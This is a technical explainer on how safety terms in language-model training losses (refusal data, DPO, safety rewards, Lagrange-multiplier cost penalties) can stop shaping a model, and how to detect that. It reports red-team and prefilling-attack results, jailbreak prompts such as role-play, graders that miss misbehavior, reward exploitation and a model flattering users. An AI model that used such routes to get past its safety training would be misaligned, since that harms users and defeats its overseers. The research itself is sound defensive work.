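# Detecting when a safety term silently stops shaping a model during training

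## Combined losses and what it means for a safety term to be dormant

Developers usually train a language model on several objectives at once. In the same run, they may reward useful answers, penalize harmful ones, and penalize drift from an earlier version of the model. A safety term is any part of this training signal meant to make the model safer. A safety term can be in the training code, with its weight set and its data loaded, and still have no effect on the model's behavior. It is dormant if this happens before the model has learned the behavior the term was meant to teach. Dormancy is easy to miss because the total loss can keep falling as the model improves on the other objectives.

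### How training changes a model

A language model takes the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, often billions of adjustable numbers, written together as $\theta$. A loss $L(\theta)$ measures how far the model's output is from what the developers want. The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ lists the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter. Each training step computes the gradient on a small batch of examples, then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Training repeats this step many thousands of times.

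$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which scales the step. The formula uses only the slope of the loss, not its value, so a model on a plateau where the loss is 5 moves no more than a model whose loss is 0.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate given responses to prompts. The loss on a prompt $x$ with response $y$ is the cross-entropy, $-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the model's probability distribution over tokens. The loss is large when the model assigns low probability to the response's tokens. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that this is the same loss as in pretraining, the first phase of training on web text, except that the code masks out the prompt. The model therefore learns to write responses rather than to predict what users ask.

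Reinforcement learning supplies no response to copy. The model writes its own responses, something scores them, and the update makes the better ones more probable. The score, or reward, may come from a program such as a unit test. It may also come from a reward model, a second network that developers train on human judgments about which of two responses is better. What drives the update is the advantage $A$, which is how much better a response scored than some baseline:

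$$\text{update direction} \;\propto\; A(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

A positive advantage raises the probability of the response, a negative one lowers it, and an advantage of zero has no effect. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used algorithm, samples several responses to one prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline. Each response's advantage is its reward minus that baseline, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

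### The combined loss and the forms a safety term takes

When there are several objectives, training minimizes their weighted sum. Since the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, each term makes its own separate contribution to the step:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_i w_i L_i(\theta), \qquad \nabla L(\theta) = \sum_i w_i \nabla L_i(\theta)$$

A reward fits the same scheme as a loss with its sign reversed. The influence of term $i$ on the current step is $w_i \nabla L_i$, so no increase in the weight can revive a term whose gradient is exactly zero. And because these contributions are vectors, two large ones can cancel. (The clean additivity holds for the raw gradient. Many reinforcement learning algorithms normalize the combined reward first, and most optimizers rescale each parameter's step afterwards, so a term's share of the final update can differ from its share of the sum.)

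The simplest safety term is a set of refusal examples in the fine-tuning data. Its weight is implicit in the data mix. If 5% of the examples in a batch are refusals, the average loss over the batch is roughly 0.05 times the refusal loss plus 0.95 times the loss on the rest. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, shows how this weight can shift without anyone changing a coefficient in the loss. Its developers used refusals as direct cross-entropy targets, alongside examples of help with benign requests and general data. They then raised the number of harmful seed prompts from 50 to 465, which produced 1,539 refusal examples, but kept the amount of general data the same. The general share fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and refusals of harmless requests nearly doubled.

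A safety reward serves the same purpose in reinforcement learning. In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team first rewarded a model only for responses that a safety classifier approved, and the model became almost perfectly safe by refusing extremely often. A hybrid reward that also penalized needless refusal raised the safety score from about 60 to over 97 without that side effect. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reserves a fixed 5% of the data mixture for safety prompts of many kinds when training its safety teacher, a specialist model, with reinforcement learning. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia trained a reward model on pairs that ranked safe responses above unsafe ones and, for harmless prompts, real answers above refusals. Such a reward model can combine safety with other qualities in a single overall score, which leaves no separate safety curve to plot.

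Developers can also treat harm as a cost with a limit. *Safe RLHF* (2023) introduced a second scoring model for harmfulness and maximized the helpfulness reward $r$ on the condition that the average cost $c$ stay at or below a threshold $d$. In the form that *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses to describe the method, the objective is the average of

$$r(x,y) - \lambda\,\big(c(x,y) - d\big)$$

where $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that rises automatically while the model violates the constraint and falls while the model meets it. Training alternates between updating the model and updating $\lambda$. The safety weight is thus a moving quantity, and zero is one of the values it can take.

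The last common form is the KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning began. The letters stand for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In practice, as *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, the training code charges the model token by token for the log-ratio between its own probability and the reference's. This protects safety only as far as the reference model was safe to begin with. A single run can combine several of these forms. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) writes the constrained problem in one line, with a reward, a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ and a cost held under a threshold $\tau$:

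$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le \tau$$

### Idle, satisfied, dormant and stalled terms

A safety term is dormant at some point in training if removing it there would leave the updates practically the same. Removal subtracts $w_s \nabla L_s$ from the combined gradient, where $s$ marks the safety term. This test needs a tolerance, such as a contribution below 1% of the total, and any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

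A dormant safety term is a problem only if the model has not reached the behavior the term was meant to produce, and the gradient alone doesn't show whether it has.

| State of the term | Would removal change the current updates? | Has the model reached the target behavior? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | No | Either | A cost penalty whose multiplier has fallen to zero |
| Satisfied (idle) | No | Yes | The model already refuses harmful requests, new ones included, so refusal examples yield almost no gradient |
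| Dormant (idle) | No | No | Every sampled response to a harmful prompt is unsafe and gets the same score, so every advantage is zero |
| Stalled | Yes | No | Refusal examples push toward refusing a kind of request, and helpfulness examples push equally hard toward answering it |

A stalled term looks like a dormant one from outside, since in both cases the behavior fails to improve. Removing the term distinguishes them. If the term was stalled, the model starts to move the other way, because only the opposing objective remains.

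These labels describe only the current training step. A satisfied term can become active again if further training erodes the behavior, and some methods rely on this. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) computes the ordinary fine-tuning update at each step and corrects it only when it would break a safety condition. Its safety term is idle by design while the condition holds comfortably, so deleting the term for being idle would be a mistake. A term can also be satisfied on one kind of prompt and dormant on another, so the label means little until the target behavior is specified.

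A developer can test whether a safety term has an effect by training without it. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) compares computer-use agents, models that operate a desktop, trained with and without safety data. With the data, they avoided 66.30% of the attacks in a safety benchmark called OS-BLIND; without it, they avoided 6.70%. The safety data clearly had an effect over the run as a whole. But on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the agents scored 49.72% with the data and 49.03% without it, so a developer who watched only the task score would hardly have noticed that the safety data was gone.

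### Why the usual curves look healthy

In *The post-training instrument cluster*, von Csefalvay (2025) criticizes the default dashboard for a fine-tuning run, which shows training loss, validation loss and gradient norm (the overall length of the gradient vector). Reinforcement learning runs add the mean reward. Each of these metrics combines all the objectives, so you can't tell from its value how much each objective contributes.

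Suppose a model has two parameters and its combined loss is a task loss plus a safety loss, both with weight 1. The learning rate is 0.01. In run A, the safety term is active. In run B, the safety loss is flat, so it contributes nothing to the combined gradient, and the task loss slopes along both parameters. For a small step, each loss falls by about the learning rate times the inner product of its own gradient with the combined gradient.

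| | Run A: safety term active | Run B: safety term idle |
|---|---|---|
| Task gradient | (3, 0) | (3, 4) |
| Safety gradient | (0, 4) | (0, 0) |
| Combined gradient | (3, 4) | (3, 4) |
| Gradient norm | 5 | 5 |
| Task loss | 2.00 → 1.91 | 2.00 → 1.75 |
| Safety loss | 0.50 → 0.34 | 0.50 → 0.50 |
| Total loss | 2.50 → 2.25 | 2.50 → 2.25 |

The total loss falls by 0.25 in both runs, and the gradient norm and parameter update are also the same. Only the split between the two terms differs, and the default dashboard doesn't show it.

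The numbers here are chosen to match exactly, but a real run can hide the loss of a safety term without such a coincidence. Suppose the task gradient has norm 10 and the safety gradient, at right angles to it, has norm 0.5. The combined norm is $\sqrt{10^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 10.01$. If the safety term vanishes, the combined norm drops by about a tenth of one percent, which ordinary variation between batches will usually hide.

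Mean reward has the same weakness. If the reward is a task score plus a safety score, a gain of 0.2 on the task alone raises the mean by the same amount as a gain of 0.1 on each. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's record of reinforcement learning runs, describes a search agent whose reward held at 0.50 while its exact-match accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The cause was the model exploiting its reward, not a dormant safety term, but the case shows that reward can hold steady while a model gets worse. Von Csefalvay reports production runs in which the loss kept decreasing and the gradient norm looked normal until the quality of the generated text collapsed. This account is one practitioner's recollection, without measurements, but it is consistent with the arithmetic above.

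*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) distinguishes failures that no measurement of the available signals can detect from failures that go unseen only because nobody has deployed a monitor that would catch them. Run B is the second kind, since plotting each loss separately would reveal the failure at once.

### What a low safety loss leaves open

Plotting the safety loss by itself is therefore worthwhile, though the plot alone may not show whether the term is dormant. In run B the safety loss was stuck at a visibly high value, but a dormant term can just as well have a low loss.

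One reason is averaging. Entesari and Fazlyab measure safety degradation as the rise in cross-entropy on a safe response, relative to the model before fine-tuning, and prove that a small average is compatible with large degradation on a fixed fraction of prompts. Suppose the limit on the average is 0.1, and 5 prompts in 100 degrade by 1.5 while the rest do not degrade at all. The average is 0.075, so the constraint holds and a Lagrange multiplier attached to it falls toward zero. Yet on those five prompts the probability of the safe response has dropped by a factor of $e^{1.5}$, about 4.5. If the aim was to preserve safe behavior on all hundred, the term is dormant. (A plain weighted penalty would still produce some gradient from the five, diluted by the other ninety-five.) The proof shows that this can happen but does not estimate how often it does. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model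 Training* (2025) addresses a similar problem with aggregate loss by tracking the loss of each example separately to find changes that the average conceals.

The ambiguity is greater in reinforcement learning. When all of GRPO's responses to a prompt earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and so is the loss from the reward. Verma logged a loss of zero on 70% of the steps of one mathematics run, though the model was learning steadily on the others, and warns that a flat loss can mean "a starved gradient, not a converged model". The loss from a safety reward is likewise zero whether the responses to a harmful prompt are all safe or all equally unsafe. Telling a satisfied term from a dormant one therefore requires checking the responses themselves, or the raw safety scores before normalization. This check covers only the prompts in the training set.

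### Four routes to dormancy

A safety term can lose its hold on the model in four ways.

- Its gradient reaches zero, because the loss has flattened or the constraint has slack.
- Normalization erases it. *MO-GRPO* (2025) reports that GRPO's advantage favors whichever reward varies most, so a safety reward with little spread can all but disappear.
- Other objectives outweigh it or cancel it (a canceled term is strictly stalled, though the model's behavior suffers in the same way). OpenAI believes that new training signals weakened the reward that had kept GPT-4o from flattering its users.
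- An error keeps it from acting at all, as when Anthropic accidentally left a dataset out of Claude Opus 4's training, an omission that Fortune (2025) reported.

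## Losses and constraints whose gradient falls to zero

Most losses are designed to flatten once a model handles an example well, because pushing further wastes effort and can distort other behavior. A safety term becomes dormant when the loss is also flat for models that still misbehave. How easily that happens depends on what the loss measures.

### Cross-entropy and logistic losses

Cross-entropy on refusal examples is the mildest case, because its gradient vanishes only when the model is nearly certain of every token in the refusal. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. If the correct token has probability $p$, the loss pushes its logit up with strength $1-p$, which is 0.5 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. By the time the gradient vanishes, the model has learned the refusal for that prompt, though a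 low training loss doesn't show how it treats new requests.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) can flatten much earlier. It trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, and in safety training the preferred response $y_s$ is safe and the other, $y_h$, is harmful. Let $g(y)$ be the change in a response's log-probability since the reference model. The loss depends on a margin $m$, which is how much more the safe response has gained than the harmful one:

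$$g(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x), \qquad m = g(y_s) - g(y_h), \qquad L = -\log\sigma(\beta m)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ sets how sensitive the loss is to the margin. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(z)$ is $-\sigma(-z)$, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla L = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\nabla m$$

The factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ multiplies everything the pair contributes to the update.

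| $\beta m$ | Loss | Factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (start of training) | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

At $\beta m = 5$, the loss term's gradient is about 75 times smaller than at the start, for the same $\nabla m$. The gradients of the other terms in a combined loss don't shrink with it.

Small changes per token can produce a margin that large, because log-probabilities add up over tokens. With $\beta = 0.5$, that margin is $m = 10$. If both responses are 100 tokens long, the model reaches it by making each token of the safe response about 5% more likely and each token of the harmful one about 5% less likely.

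The margin is also purely relative. If the log-probability of the safe response falls by 2 during training and that of the harmful response falls by 12, the margin is again 10 and the loss is close to zero. The safe response is now about seven times less likely than before, but DPO will do almost nothing to correct this.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (*Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, 2025) identify this as a weakness of DPO for teaching refusals and call it "premature gradient saturation". They show that once the safe response's logit has gained at least $C$ more than the harmful one's, the factor is at most about $e^{-\beta C}$, and conclude that DPO stops raising the safe response as soon as it is slightly ahead. At their setting of $\beta = 0.5$, a lead of 1 still leaves a factor of 0.38, so the conclusion holds only for larger leads.

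DOOR, an alternative to DPO, trains the refusal with cross-entropy and suppresses the harmful response with a separate loss. The gradient term that raises the safe response's logit therefore has a constant weight of 1. DOOR's loss still flattens as the refusal approaches certainty, because another gradient term lowers all logits and cancels the first. But it flattens at a high absolute probability of refusing, whereas DPO's loss flattens once the refusal has a large lead over one particular harmful answer.

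The experiments are consistent with this explanation but don't isolate it as the cause. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B, then attacked them by prefilling, writing the opening of a harmful answer and letting the model continue. On Llama, the attack succeeded 54.7% of the time against the original model, 21.0% after DPO, 7.1% after cross-entropy training on refusals and 5.5% after DOOR. On Gemma, the corresponding rates were 34.6%, 6.0%, 1.0% and 0.9%. After a harmful opening, DPO made safe tokens less likely than they were in the original model.

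Saturation explains why DPO fails to repair a drop like that, but it can't cause one. Zhao and colleagues suspect the cause is that probability drifts toward responses outside the training pairs. In at least one test, though, DPO did about as well as cross-entropy training. This was on Llama against GCG, an attack that appends an optimized string of characters to the prompt (13.3% for DPO and 14.3% for cross-entropy).

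### Penalties on an average

The logistic loss only approaches zero, but a hinge reaches it. A hinge loss, or rectified penalty, is exactly zero on one side of a threshold and rises in a straight line on the other. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* applies one to the average cost of the model's responses, where the cost model scores each response from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe). With a fixed weight $\lambda$ and a threshold $d$, the penalty and its gradient are

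$$\lambda\,\max\big(\mathbb{E}[c]-d,\;0\big), \qquad \lambda\,\mathbf{1}\{\mathbb{E}[c]>d\}\;\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[c]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the average cost exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the threshold is 0.05 and the model gives a fully harmful answer, with cost 1, to 1% of prompts and a harmless answer, with cost 0, to the rest. The average cost is 0.01, which is below the threshold, so the penalty and its gradient are zero, even on the prompts where the model does harm. The penalty would stay at zero until the model gave harmful answers to more than 5% of prompts.

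A hinge on each response separately would instead penalize the harmful 1%, each of which exceeds the threshold by 0.95. The average penalty would be $0.0095\lambda$, and the gradient would come entirely from those prompts. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* uses this stricter form when choosing among several finished responses, but not in training, on the grounds that enforcing a limit on every possible response makes optimization brittle.

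Batch size also affects whether the penalty switches on, because the code averages only over the responses it has just sampled. In a batch of 4, a single harmful answer raises the average to 0.25 and switches the penalty on, which would happen in about 4% of batches in the example. A batch of 256 needs 13 harmful answers, but the expected number is between two and three, so the penalty would almost never switch on. A developer who moves to larger batches for efficiency could therefore turn off a safety term without changing its weight or threshold.

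How often the penalty was off in the method's own experiments is unclear. The listed thresholds are −0.4 and −0.5, but costs range from 0 to 1, so under the printed formula every batch would exceed the threshold and the penalty would always be on. If the code follows the sign convention of *Safe RLHF*, which adds $d$ to the cost, the thresholds are 0.4 and 0.5, and the penalty would be off for a batch of 4 with one fully harmful answer.

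*Safe RLHF* has the same problem for a different reason. Its original goal is stricter, a cost of at most zero for every response to every prompt. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, the method limits the average cost instead. A model can therefore meet the limit while some of its responses still have a cost above zero.

### How the multiplier in *Safe RLHF* rises and decays

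*Safe RLHF* enforces its limit with a Lagrange multiplier, which changes during the run. Training repeats a cycle:

1. The model answers a batch of prompts, and the cost model scores the answers. Positive scores mean harmful.
2. The code updates a moving average of the costs and compares it with the limit. Call the difference $J$, which is positive during a violation.
3. The code adjusts the multiplier by $\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k J_k$, where $\alpha$ is a learning rate.
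4. The code updates the model, giving the helpfulness objective a weight of $1/(1+\lambda)$ and the cost objective a weight of $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$.

At $\lambda = 1$ the two objectives count equally. At $\lambda = 0.01$ the cost objective gets about 1% of the weight.

The logarithm keeps $\lambda$ above zero, so the safety term never switches off completely. But the extra $\lambda_k$ on the right-hand side makes $\lambda$ change slowly when it is small. If $J$ stays constant, $1/\lambda$ changes by roughly $-\alpha J$ per update. *Safe RLHF* used $\alpha = 0.04$ in its second and third rounds. With that value, if $\lambda$ starts at 1 and the cost stays one unit under the limit ($J = -1$), $1/\lambda$ reaches 41 after 1,000 updates, so $\lambda$ is about 0.024. If the model then changes and the cost jumps to one unit over the limit, $\lambda$ needs about another 1,000 updates to return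 to 1.

| Updates since the violation began | $\lambda$ | Weight of the cost objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.024 | 2.4% |
| 500 | 0.048 | 4.5% |
| 900 | 0.2 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 50% |

The penalty has almost no effect for the first 500 updates, even though the constraint is violated and the multiplier is rising throughout. If the run ends before the multiplier recovers, the penalty hardly acts at all. A larger violation shortens the delay, to 200 updates at five units over the limit, while the moving average lengthens it somewhat. These figures are calculated from the published formula, and $J$ would vary in a real run.

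By contrast, the textbook multiplier, $\lambda \leftarrow \max(0, \lambda + \alpha J)$, falls from 1 to exactly zero in 25 updates with the same numbers, and needs only 25 more to return to 1.

Even that version lags. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the multiplier adds up past violations, which control engineers call integral control. It therefore keeps growing while the cost is over the limit and peaks just as the cost comes back down to it. The oversized penalty then pushes the cost well below the limit, the multiplier shrinks, and the cycle starts again. In a simulated robot task, they found that the cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart. They add that convergence proofs for these methods assume the multiplier changes more slowly than the model, so the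 model can make many violating updates before the penalty takes full effect.

### Faster multipliers

Stooke and colleagues' remedy is a PID controller, the standard feedback rule in engineering. In simplified form it sets

$$\lambda_k = \max\Big(0,\; K_P J_k + K_I \sum_{i\le k} J_i + K_D\,(J_k - J_{k-1})\Big)$$

The sum is the old multiplier. The $K_P$ part responds to the current violation, so with $K_P = 1$ a violation of one unit immediately adds 1 to the weight. The $K_D$ part adds weight while the cost is rising, possibly before the cost reaches the limit. Stooke and colleagues warn that this part may be prone to instability.

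An augmented Lagrangian has a similar effect because it adds a quadratic penalty of strength $\rho$. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses one to compensate for slow multiplier updates. The weight on the cost gradient becomes $\max(0, \lambda + \rho J)$. With $\rho = 1$ and a multiplier that has decayed to almost nothing, a violation of one unit again immediately produces a weight of about 1. The weight is still exactly zero once the cost is more than $\lambda/\rho$ under the limit.

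Researchers disagree about whether PID control helps much in practice. Stooke and colleagues reported the best results at the time on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between the PID version and an ordinary multiplier, even after considerable tuning. On one driving task, the PID version had a lower mean cost (13.72 against 16.65), but the cost that only 1% of episodes exceeded was higher (83 against 64). These results all come from control tasks, and language models may behave differently.

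A multiplier that adapts faster does not help when an average masks harm in particular situations. Zhang and colleagues argue that a single multiplier makes a system too cautious where it is already safe and leaves it unsafe in dangerous situations. They train a network that outputs a separate multiplier for each situation. As the system's behavior shifts during training, this network can lose the penalties it learned for situations that are still hazardous. The overall penalty then looks active even though the penalties for those situations are inactive.

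### Fixed penalties or adaptive multipliers

*Safe RLHF* supports adaptive weights by comparing them with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Fixed weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, improved one objective but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of the adaptive version in GPT-4 evaluations.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* argues instead for a fixed penalty, because a multiplier takes tuning and its guarantee holds only on average over the iterations of training. A fixed penalty applies at full strength as soon as the average cost crosses the threshold. The method also introduces a new cost model, so its developers trained all four combinations to separate the effects of the two changes. Human reviewers then judged the share of safe responses on the developers' own prompts and on JailbreakBench, a public set of 200 prompts designed to get around safety training.

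| Cost model | Prompts | Adaptive multiplier | Fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| From *Safe RLHF* | Own | 64.0% | 70.3% |
| From *Safe RLHF* | JailbreakBench | 57.0% | 67.5% |
| New | Own | 75.3% | 93.6% |
| New | JailbreakBench | 71.0% | 91.5% |

The fixed penalty did better in every pairing, and far better with the new cost model. This is decent evidence that a fixed penalty can work, but weaker evidence against adaptive weights, because the fixed weight was 20 and a strong penalty should enforce a limit more firmly than a weak one whether or not it adapts. A second experiment has the same problem, since it compared a weight that varied between 3 and 10 with one fixed at 30. The varying weight brought roughly half of the responses to jailbreak prompts under the safety threshold. The fixed weight brought all of them under it, but made many harmless answers much less helpful.

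The two sides also tested different kinds of penalty. The fixed weights in *Safe RLHF* applied to the cost at all times, whereas a rectified penalty is supposed to stop once the average cost is acceptable. So a single always-on weight can be hard to choose even if a strong penalty that switches off works better than a slow multiplier. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* acknowledges that the right fixed weight depends on the task, and lists stable adaptive weights as a goal for future work.

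For the fixed penalty, *Certifiable Safe RLHF* proves that the best solution exceeds the cost limit by at most $\epsilon$ if $\lambda \ge R_{\max}/\epsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ bounds the size of the reward. The proof also assumes that the best model within the limit has an average reward of at least zero. This doesn't guarantee that a trained model will meet the bound, because training may not find the best solution and the developers chose $\lambda$ by trial, without using $R_{\max}$.

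*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that two multiplier-based algorithms converge to a global optimum at a known rate, which gives them a stronger foundation than the original method had. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that *Safe RLHF* offers no formal guarantee about how likely the trained model is to satisfy its constraint.

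Training can converge to a model that satisfies the limit after violating it many times along the way. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore requires every version of the model that runs during training to satisfy all the harmlessness constraints, a stricter requirement that a lagging multiplier can't meet.

The fixed penalty has a clear advantage against dormancy because it returns at full strength when the measured average gets worse. Neither approach responds when the average stays low but the harm is concentrated in a few prompts.

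### Easy prompts and graders that stop firing

Every method so far depends on the costs of the responses the model produces in training. If the training prompts are too easy, those costs drop and the safety term's gradient falls to zero, regardless of how the model would respond to other prompts.

*Safe RLHF* describes this problem in a model trained over three rounds. As training went on, the model answered most of the safety prompts from public datasets safely. From the second round, researchers attacked the latest model and added the prompts that succeeded to the prompt set. Some of these exposed weaknesses that the original data had missed. The first-round model, for example, declined to name an ideal murder weapon but then discussed knives and guns. Other prompts got harmful answers through role-play, or by asking for the advantages of something harmful.

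The model came close to satisfying the safety term on the old prompts, so the term was losing its effect on the broader goal of making the model harmless, and only new prompts could restore it. By the end of the third round, the share of harmful responses on a separate evaluation set had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%. The new prompts probably caused part of this drop, but the three rounds also differed in other ways, so the figures don't show how much.

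Easy prompts can also keep a penalty from triggering by lowering the average cost. If 20 difficult prompts in a set of 100 have an average cost of 0.2 and the rest have zero cost, the average over the whole set is 0.04, which is below the threshold of 0.05 from the earlier example. If the developer had trained on the difficult prompts alone, the same model would have triggered the penalty.

A penalty on responses that a grader flags also stops affecting training once the grader flags none, because every response then gets the same score. This is the intended outcome if the model has stopped misbehaving, but the penalty can also drop to zero while the misbehavior continues in forms the grader misses, as Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*.

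Graders can saturate at the harmful end too. The cost model in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* passes its raw score through the logistic function, so raw scores of 4 and 8 become costs of 0.982 and 0.9997. These differ by less than 0.02, though the second response may be far worse. A model that produces only responses in this range gets little signal about how to become less harmful. The paper acknowledges that treating safety as yes-or-no leaves out degrees of harm, and suggests severity scales as an improvement.

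A safety term can also stay active when its gradient should be zero. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports that, on 1,000 labeled examples, the cost model from *Safe RLHF* caught all 534 unsafe responses but also marked 422 of the 466 safe ones as unsafe. One suspected cause is a ranking term in the cost model's training that outweighs the safety labels. With such a cost model, the measured cost can stay high after the model being trained has become safe, so a large, steady safety gradient doesn't prove that the term is useful.

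### Telling satisfied terms from dormant ones

The data that separates a satisfied term from a dormant one depends on the loss.

| Safety term | Satisfied if | Dormant if | Data that tells them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal examples with near-zero cross-entropy | The model also refuses new harmful requests | It refuses only requests like those in training | Refusal rate on held-out requests |
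| DPO pairs with a large margin | The safe response is likely in absolute terms | It leads the harmful one but is still unlikely | The log-probability of each response, plotted separately, and fresh samples |
| Rectified penalty with the average under the threshold | Costs are low on every kind of prompt | A few prompts carry most of the cost | Costs by prompt and by category, including the highest ones |
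| Multiplier near zero | The current cost is under the limit, with no concentrated harm | Violations have returned and the multiplier has not caught up | The multiplier and the unsmoothed cost on one chart, plus costs by prompt |
| Penalty from a grader that flags nothing | An independent check finds no harm either | The check finds harm that the grader missed | Human review, or a different grader, on a sample of responses |

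Whether a term counts as satisfied or dormant sometimes depends on how the developer states its target. In the example with harm on 1% of prompts, with the same model and gradient, the term is satisfied if it was meant to keep the average cost under 0.05 but dormant if it was meant to prevent fully harmful answers.

Small samples can easily miss rare harmful answers. If 1% of prompts draw a harmful answer, a random check of 100 prompts will find none of them 37% of the time. Checking about 300 prompts lowers that chance to 5%. If developers already suspect which prompts are risky, sampling more heavily from those takes less work than enlarging the whole check.

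## Safety training that changes only the first words of a response

A low average can hide a dormant safety term within a single response as well as across prompts. The loss on a response is a sum of per-token contributions, so a safety term can be active at some token positions and idle at others without the total showing which.

### Shallow safety alignment

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) calls safety alignment shallow if training changes the model's predictions mainly over the first few tokens of its output. This is possible because refusals tend to start the same way. On HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time.

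Qi and colleagues also tested base models, the versions from before safety training. Base Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When its answers had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. For Gemma-7B it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base models already tend to continue this opening with a refusal, so safety training can make a model look safe just by making the opening likely.

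To find out whether real safety training takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues paired each request $x$ with a harmful answer $y$. At each position $t$, they gave the aligned model and its base model the same first $t-1$ tokens of the answer and compared their predictions for the next one:

$$D_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

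In both the Llama and Gemma models, $D_t$ was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the aligned model's predictions were close to the base model's. Llama-2-7B-Chat's behavior was consistent with this. It complied 42.1% of the time when 5 tokens of the harmful answer were prefilled, and 57.0% of the time when 40 were.

Qi and colleagues attribute the problem to the training data. People who write example responses don't start a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never samples a harmful opening, so training rarely penalizes what it would write after one.

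### The autoregressive consistency theorem

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical explanation in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. They use "autoregressive consistency" to mean a model's tendency to continue a response in the direction it has already taken. Their theorem assumes an extreme form of this tendency, in which the base model gives each next token after some position $t_c$ a probability above $1-\epsilon$ in every training response, safe or harmful.

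The argument for a single step is short:

1. When one token has nearly all the probability, changing the logits barely changes the probabilities. If $A_t$ is the matrix of derivatives of the probabilities with respect to the logits, then $\|A_t\|_F^2 < 2\epsilon$, where the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries.
2. If the derivatives of the logits with respect to the parameters have norm at most $C$, the chain rule gives $\|\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\|_F < C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ for the late positions.
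3. Cross-entropy uses the logarithm of the probability, so its gradient at each late token is smaller than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}/(1-\epsilon)$. DPO's gradient is a weighted difference of such terms, so a similar bound applies.

The proof then extends this to $K$ steps by induction. Suppose that after step $k$ the late tokens still have probability above $1-\epsilon_k$. The next update can change those probabilities only slightly, even if early tokens produced most of it, so a slightly weaker version of the assumption still holds:

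$$\epsilon_{k+1} - \epsilon_k = s_k\Big(C\sqrt{2\epsilon_k} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,B\,s_k\Big)$$

Here $s_k$ is the length of the update (the learning rate times the gradient norm), and $B$ bounds the second derivatives of the probabilities. Adding up the steps shows that the late predictions end within $\epsilon_K-\epsilon_0$ of the base model's.

The theorem limits the learning rate in inverse proportion to the number of steps $K$, so it covers only training that moves the parameters a limited distance. It also assumes that training succeeds at the early positions.

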